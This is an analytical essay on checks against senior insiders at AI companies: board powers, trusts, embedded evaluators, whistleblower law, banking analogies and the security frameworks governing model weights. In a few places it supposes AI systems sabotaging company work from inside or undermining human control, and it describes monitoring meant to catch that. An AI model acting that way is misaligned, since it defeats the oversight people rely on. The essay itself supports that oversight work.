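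The board had the votes to remove Altman, but it lost control of the company within five days. It had not prepared the staff or the investors, and it replaced one interim chief executive with another over the weekend. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, a board member who had changed his mind. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

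Employees had various reasons to sign. Many admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly, and a planned sale of staff shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, was now in doubt. The directors could not run the company without its staff, and Altman outlasted them because he had somewhere else to go and could take most of the staff with him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman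 to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report. The summary may well be fair, but Altman had been back in charge for more than three months when it appeared, and the directors who received the findings had joined or stayed under the deal that brought him back.

The board might have won if it had first completed an inquiry, published its evidence and lined up a successor the staff would accept. But each of these steps would have made it harder to keep the plan from Altman.

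### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave part of the power to choose its directors to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose small group of trustees has no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic designed that number to grow to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but the directors they elect can vote to do so.

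The trust received further powers in April 2026 through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of its deployed models, and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The trustees, the board and all full-time employees receive an unredacted version of the company's safety roadmap, which is not available to the public.

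These additions make it harder for management to keep information from the trust. Management can't simply pick a lenient reviewer, and the trustees no longer need an invitation to be briefed. But managers still write the briefings, and a Risk Report covers what models might do, so a trustee could read every Risk Report without learning that an executive had asked for a copy of the weights. A right to question the security staff in private, or to hire an investigator, would be more useful against that kind of act.

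The powers also differ in how firmly they bind the company. The right to elect directors comes with the trust's shares, but the right to request reviews comes from a policy, and a later version of that policy could narrow it. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and May 2026, counting a complete rewrite.

The power that the shares give the trust is also limited. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic described the arrangement as an experiment that might need correcting, which is a reasonable argument for an untried design. But the override also means that a chief executive with enough support among stockholders could get around the trustees. And if staff threatened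 to leave with a dismissed chief executive, the trust's directors would face much the same problem as OpenAI's board.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they could verify that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An embedded evaluator might overhear that something is wrong, which is less likely for trustees and directors who visit only from time to time.

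Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work under this arrangement. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

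OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can ask them to delay publication or remove confidential information. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine human control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's.

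| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and evaluations, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Public comment | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
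| Power to block a decision | None announced | None announced |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let assessors in and the four it chose are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader, deeper access, so the narrow terms may be temporary, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

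The agreement also stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will see at least one such model. If an executive misused one of these models, the public report would have to leave out any results about it.

Transluce cannot block anything itself, but it can still report such a problem to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The committee receives Transluce's findings without redactions and hears access disputes that executives have not resolved. It can also halt the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The reporting line to this committee is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, though halting a release would not stop an executive from using the model in private.

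METR's first assessment at Anthropic shows how much evidence redactions can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

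Readers at least know that something is missing, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models, not on current ones, so the review may not have prompted the statement.

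An unnamed source told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can be information a company considers a trade secret. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators publish and discussed having employees watch them work. The companies have a legitimate worry, because evaluators who visit several competitors could carry secrets between them. But a junior employee is less likely to tell an evaluator about the chief executive when a company observer is in the room.

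Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which answer part of the criticism by removing Anthropic's veto. The rest of the criticism still applies, because Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, so a chief executive who disliked its questions could try to end the arrangement. METR's main protection at present is that ending it would be public and embarrassing, especially after a promise by Amodei himself.

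Money is another way to put pressure on an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR and Transluce avoid the problem by refusing payment, but they must find money elsewhere. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including through funding.

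Even evaluators with secure funding and full access would lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. This problem is serious for judging models but much smaller for judging executives. An evaluator can check whether two people approved the copying of model weights, and whether one of them worked for the other, without any new science. The announced assessments mostly concern how models behave, so someone would have to add that check to the evaluators' job.

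### Legal protection for employees who report

Tips from employees expose more fraud than any other source, and an AI company's employees are likely to know about a leader's misconduct before an outsider does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars companies that train the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

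If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

The act also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and inform their officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. This exception addresses the main weakness of ordinary reporting, which is that reports often reach the person they accuse. Friends of the accused who are also officers or directors may still receive the report.

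SB 53 has several gaps that matter against a senior insider:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A systems engineer who merely notices an odd transfer may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with suitable authority. Journalists and embedded evaluators are not on the list.
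- It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Giving the weights to a business partner might not obviously qualify.

The act penalizes the company, not the executive, by up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency rules. Reuters reports that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, a million times the maximum penalty for a violation.

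Company policies can fill some of the gaps. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the Responsible Scaling Policy. The informal route should help employees who are unsure what they have seen, as most witnesses probably are. But a promise not to retaliate protects employees best when someone other than the accused decides whether retaliation has occurred.

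Contracts can discourage reports too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, Altman said he was embarrassed and the company released former employees from the terms.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

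The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. A company can also enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work it finds inconvenient. SB 53 might not settle the matter, because it doesn't list an outside evaluator among the people employees may safely report to. The researchers could still be protected if they had raised the same concerns through a listed channel and lost their jobs for doing so.

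The uncertainty weakens oversight. Five weeks later OpenAI signed its agreement with METR, and its employees had to consider how talking to METR's evaluators might harm them. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides. It would also help if the Safety and Security Committee, or another body that executives don't control, reviewed any dismissal over contact with an evaluator before it took effect.

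### Removing a banker from the industry

Anthropic compared METR's place in its offices to that of the resident examiners whom regulators station in the largest US banks. Examiners and METR staff both sit among employees and read internal documents, but a bank can't send its examiners home, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so they lack METR's freedom to publish, and their power comes from the regulator's ability to act on what they find.

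Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a federal regulator can remove a bank's officers and directors and ban them from the industry. It has to establish three things:

1. The person broke a law or order, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank.
2. The bank suffered or will probably suffer a loss, its depositors' interests were harmed, or the person benefited.
3. The person acted dishonestly or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

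The banker is entitled to a hearing and can appeal to a federal court. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the regulator can suspend the banker immediately, and the banker then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. The regulator can still bring a case for six years after the banker resigns. A banned person who goes back to work at a bank without permission risks up to five years in prison.

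A chief executive can't dismiss or outvote a regulator that can ban people from banking, and would struggle to outlast it. A bank's staff could threaten to resign in protest, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, but they couldn't restore a banned chief executive, and no other bank could hire that person. Most of Altman's leverage came from being able to take a job elsewhere, which a ban prevents.

The power to remove a leader works only if someone is willing to use it on incomplete evidence, and regulators don't always use their powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough to get them fixed.

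No US agency has a comparable power to remove the head of an AI company for handling a model unsafely. Courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. That would cover a leader who lied to shareholders about a theft, but not necessarily one who committed it. If the government could dismiss the head of an AI company, it could use the threat of dismissal to gain control of the company's models, so the grounds for removal would have to be narrow and the appeal quick.

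### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks also use required leave, a simpler check that needs no new law. In 1995 the FDIC advised them to have officers and employees take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. The Federal Reserve issued similar guidance in 1996 for staff in sensitive positions, who should not do their jobs remotely while they are away. Someone else has to do their work during the leave, which should last long enough for pending transactions to clear.

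Many frauds need daily attention. A trader who hides losses has to answer queries and move false entries before anyone checks them, which is hard while on leave without system access. Kerviel reportedly took only four days off in 2007.

Requiring a two-week absence works poorly against quick fraud. Hanes transferred Heartland's money out over 39 days. If the bank had picked the dates of his absence at random, the chance of overlap with those 39 days would have been about 52 in 365, or one in seven. Even with an overlap, the absence would have helped only if his replacement had asked about the transfers.

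At an AI company, the same distinction applies between a single theft of weights and longer abuses. A deputy who took over for two weeks would find no trace of weights copied months before, but might well discover a confidential project that needed the chief executive's regular approval, or a private account on an unreleased model. The board would have to choose the deputy and suspend the chief executive's access and authority during the leave. Otherwise the chief executive could keep the abuse going with a phone call. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to require its leaders to take such leave, although either board could easily introduce the requirement.

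## What AI security frameworks require for insiders

No US or EU law specifies who must approve copying an AI company's model weights. Most existing rules come from the companies themselves, and several refer to a scale RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study of model weights ranks a company's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The study describes each kind of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation.

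| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
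| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In RAND's security levels, insiders first appear by name at SL3. A company aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to consider them again, because a state can bribe or blackmail an employee. RAND advises companies to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and run a programme to detect insider threats. In 2024 it thought no company could yet reach SL5. In their draft standard, which includes hardware limits and two-person rooms, Thiergart and colleagues try to work out what SL5 would involve.

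The security level (SL) scale ranks defenses by the resources and skill of the attackers they can stop, but a chief executive who orders a copy of the weights needs little of either. A company could keep out a foreign intelligence service and still let its chief executive choose who approves access. An SL4 rating would therefore not show whether the company could refuse the chief executive's order.

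### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic has made most of its promises about weight security in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Later versions required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" once a model needed the third level of protection, ASL-3.

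Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, who have no such access.

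"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill. A new engineer who can request access is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the finance department without such access is a basic one. Authority doesn't matter either, so a chief executive with no account on these systems and no right to request one would count as a basic insider.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that many people with basic technical training might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The second was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require stolen weights.

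This argument is reasonable for those two dangers. It does not cover an insider who wants the model for private gain or for power inside the company, and in either case a single thief is enough.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier proposed upload limits to protect weights, disagreed in a post that month. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could access systems that process weights, and he suspected it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop the employee may therefore struggle to stop the criminals, whom the standard still covered.

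Greenblatt also objected to the timing. Anthropic lowered the requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, when it would have had to meet that requirement. He added that employees can easily judge security by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer aims to stop them, they lose this simple way to notice that the company is falling short.

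Anthropic still applied two-party control to the staff it had excluded from its promise. It had planned similar controls since at least October 2024, when it listed multi-party authorization, temporary permissions and research tools that give no direct access to weights. The plan also included decoy files made to look like model weights, to reveal anyone who went looking for them. Anthropic's controls on these staff therefore went further than its promise, but it can relax the extra controls without breaking its policy.

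The October 2024 plan assigned oversight of security programmes to an Executive Risk Council sponsored by the company's leaders. This means security is represented at the top of the company, which helps it get money and staff. It also means that the people overseeing the controls are senior insiders or report to them.

### Are a cloud company's executives insiders?

Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so copies of its weights are stored in other companies' data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was therefore violating its own policy. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), starts from the policy's list of attackers that ASL-3 should stop, which included corporate espionage teams.

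Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude models in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could control the access records that Anthropic might want to check. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights. Such an executive is an insider at the cloud company, with authority over both the machines and the people guarding them.

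Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models run and made no exceptions for cloud providers. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 had listed insider threat protections, multi-party code review and approval of access among the controls required of partners. When Habryka asked whether those protections would hold against a cloud company's executives, Clinton answered that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

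Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at AI's current level. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These are personal estimates, but even 6% is high for an event that he compared to Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

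Much of the argument was about what "insider" meant. Habryka and the people he consulted took it to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Karnofsky read it as anyone with authorised access, and cited a US government definition that seemed to support him. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, compared with the 50 to 100 he had assumed. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which Habryka noted is a much larger category.

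Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the policy listed "internal employees" and attached the definition of insiders to that phrase. Karnofsky has a good reason to care less about it, since he was most worried about terrorists with limited skills, who can't order a cloud executive to do anything. Both agreed that the next version should be clearer, and Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice of cloud providers especially reckless.

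Anthropic is now building its own data centres. In October 2026 it added the data centres' physical security to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to complete by July 2027. Owning them makes Anthropic less dependent on another company's executives, but gives its own leaders authority over more of the guards and machines.

### Version 3 and the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it had come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid. The policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections. It does not define basic or sophisticated insiders outside its record of past changes, so the dispute with Habryka remains unresolved.

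Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. One recommendation is that once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the most access should get no significant help from the company's models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

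The recommendation explicitly includes the chief executive in the threat model, which is unusual. But it allows for "controls and/or monitoring", so a developer could try to meet it with detective controls alone. It concerns people who get around the rules for using models, while a separate recommendation covers theft of weights and calls for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so the recommendation describes what it thinks a developer in its own position should do. Anthropic has promised to delay its models until it can meet its recommendations, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. If the competitors that will soon have one all have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match theirs. Otherwise it can continue without restricting its chief executive in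 the way it recommends.

The chief executive also helps judge whether the restrictions are good enough. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create similar risks anyway.

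Employees can report breaches of the policy to more than one person. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Version 3.4 has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports.

### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's main plan for monitoring its own insiders is "eyes on everything", a goal in its safety roadmap with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company intends to collect central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for security threats, signs that someone has manipulated a model's training, and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

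An AI reviewer could be much better than the systems that missed Hanssen and Snowden. It could compare an engineer's downloads with the project that supposedly required them, and connect small anomalies that would otherwise reach different teams, as they did at Société Générale.

How well it works against a senior insider depends partly on who receives an alert, which neither the policy nor the roadmap's public description of the goal specifies. If an alert about the chief executive goes to a security manager, that manager faces the same choice as Heartland's chief financial officer. Also sending alerts about executives to the board or the trust would avoid this and cost almost nothing.

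The two documents also don't specify who can switch the monitoring off, exempt a project from it or change what the AI looks for. The board must approve changes to the policy, but the roadmap's goals are easier to change. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It has already retired one goal, on keeping its models in line with their published principles, and moved the deadline for another. It announced both changes, so an outsider could at least notice if it dropped the monitoring goal.

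The plan to gather, store and analyse records covers only detection, and neither document mentions stopping a suspicious action before it finishes. Anthropic may intend to add blocking, or may already do it in some systems. Its February 2026 risk report has sections on monitoring proposed code changes and on "offline" (after-the-event) monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic has said that the offline monitors it uses on customers' conversations can be more thorough than live ones but cannot intervene right away.

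The roadmap's October 2026 updates cover several other goals but not this one. Anthropic had expected to achieve most of its goals, including this one, by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research. About seven weeks before the target date, it announced that it had met its threshold for such acceleration.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report adds

Anthropic's risk reports describe the protections around its models in more detail than its policy does. The February and August 2026 reports each have an appendix on model weight security. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was the biggest reason for changes throughout the August report, including in that appendix. That ability is a reason to strengthen defences against outsiders and against ordinary insiders, who can now get expert help from an AI model.

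The August report also disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates how much traffic can go unfiltered while a company believes its safeguard is working. Nobody has suggested that a leader switched the filters off to hide something. But if a company can overlook a missing control for most of a year, a deliberate exemption for an executive's project might last just as long.

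Anthropic tried out an AI reviewer on the report itself. It gave a Claude model access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. This is a promising use of AI against senior insiders because the reviewer checked what management was about to tell the public, but Anthropic still chose the reviewer, its instructions and the records it could see. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that the company had voluntarily disclosed so much, some of it alarming, but his praise assumes that it had not left out the worst.

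### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong security for models that reach its "High" capability level. Staff should have only the access their jobs require, and the company should audit that access regularly. Access to weights needs strong authentication and "may require additional approvals". Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from several people, and staff monitor security logs around the clock.

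Because the framework uses the word "may", OpenAI is free to let one person access the weights alone. The framework doesn't specify whether executives need the same approvals as other staff or who can waive them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The board can reverse their decision if it learns enough in time.

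The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels and recommends stronger security for models that could accelerate or automate AI research than for most others. The framework leaves the choice of controls largely open and doesn't discuss executives as possible attackers.

The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was more specific. At one level of security, Google's systems would stop anyone outside the core research team from accessing a model's weights on their own, "with exceptions granted on the basis of business need". The framework did not say who would grant these exceptions, and an executive can usually cite a business need.

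Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) restricts access to a high-risk model to a core research team. It restricts a critical-risk model to a small number of experts and calls for protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording explicitly allows Meta to do less because of the cost of security. The framework does not specify who selects the experts or whether an executive can be one of them.

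### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats. Two months earlier, Anthropic had made an exception for staff with access to weights, but the code makes none.

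The code is more detailed than most company frameworks. Under it, developers should keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files, limit access to the people and software that need it, and review these permissions at least every six months. They should also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights, and commission outside security reviews.

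These measures would make theft by ordinary staff much harder. They do not require two people to approve access, and a background check is unlikely to reveal much about a chief executive the board already knows well. A company can replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. This allows for better technology, but the company is the first to judge whether the substitutes are equivalent.

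California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", but it does not prescribe any particular control. Internal parties presumably include executives, but an executive with the power to authorise a transfer could argue that the transfer was authorised.

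The law mainly makes published promises harder to ignore, by penalising materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework. This favours vague wording, because a developer that promises "appropriate access controls" will rarely face a clear accusation of breaking its promise, while one that promises two-party approval for everyone, including the chief executive, could. Anthropic handles its obligations under laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

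### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Detective measures | Preventive measures | Are executives named as people to restrain? | Who can grant exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 and related documents | Central records reviewed by AI (planned) | Two-party control of access to weights, egress limits | Yes, but only in a recommendation to the industry | Not specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Access audits, constant log monitoring | Limited access, possible extra approvals for weights | No | Not specified |
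| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Follow RAND's levels | Follow RAND's levels | No | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not specified | Access for a core team or a few experts | No | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Device register, access reviews, outside security reviews | Encryption, authorised users only, background checks | No | Company may substitute equivalent measures |
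| SB 53, 2025 | Reports of serious incidents | Whatever the company's framework describes | No, though it mentions "internal parties" | Not specified |

A company may have stricter internal rules than it publishes, partly because a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. But it could name the office that grants exceptions, or confirm that its chief executive cannot grant them, without telling attackers anything useful.

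### OpenAI's security record

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and that no customer data had been taken.

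That judgement may have been correct, but the people who made it were also responsible for the security that had failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo saying the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason, but the company denied this.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company kept some of its technology on isolated computers, used fingerprint checks on certain rooms and blocked internet connections that lacked explicit approval. It had also introduced "tents" for secret projects, which meant staff could discuss a project only with others in the same tent. These controls are mostly preventive and should restrain ordinary employees. Their effect on executives depends on who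 approves connections and admits people to tents. The recorder that staff found in an executive conference room in September 2026 shows that information can still leak from meetings, however well a company protects its computers.

### What strict controls cost

The strongest argument against stricter controls is that they slow research, and a company that falls behind may lose influence to less careful competitors. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it won't commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning applies to a company that moves all its research onto isolated networks while its competitors work normally.

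Companies have published little evidence about how much these restrictions hinder work. Anthropic has released no figure for its isolated prototypes. The *Financial Times* found that OpenAI's tents sometimes made work difficult because people were told either everything about a project or nothing.

Compartments can also weaken oversight. Anthropic used to give its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the complete version to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. The change reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number who could notice that a report is misleading.

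Some controls seem much less burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly slowed engineering, partly because Claude helped review routine ones. At that time 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. The claim about speed is plausible because most code changes need a reviewer anyway, though a company has an interest in playing down the burden of its own controls.

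A rough calculation shows that some strict controls can take far more staff time than others. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and receives 300 requests a week for direct access to weights. If each request takes an approver ten minutes, approvals take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. If isolated networks made every researcher 5% less productive, the company would lose the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers. Requiring approval for the chief executive's requests too would add very little to the approvers' hours, because a chief executive seldom has a reason to handle the weights.
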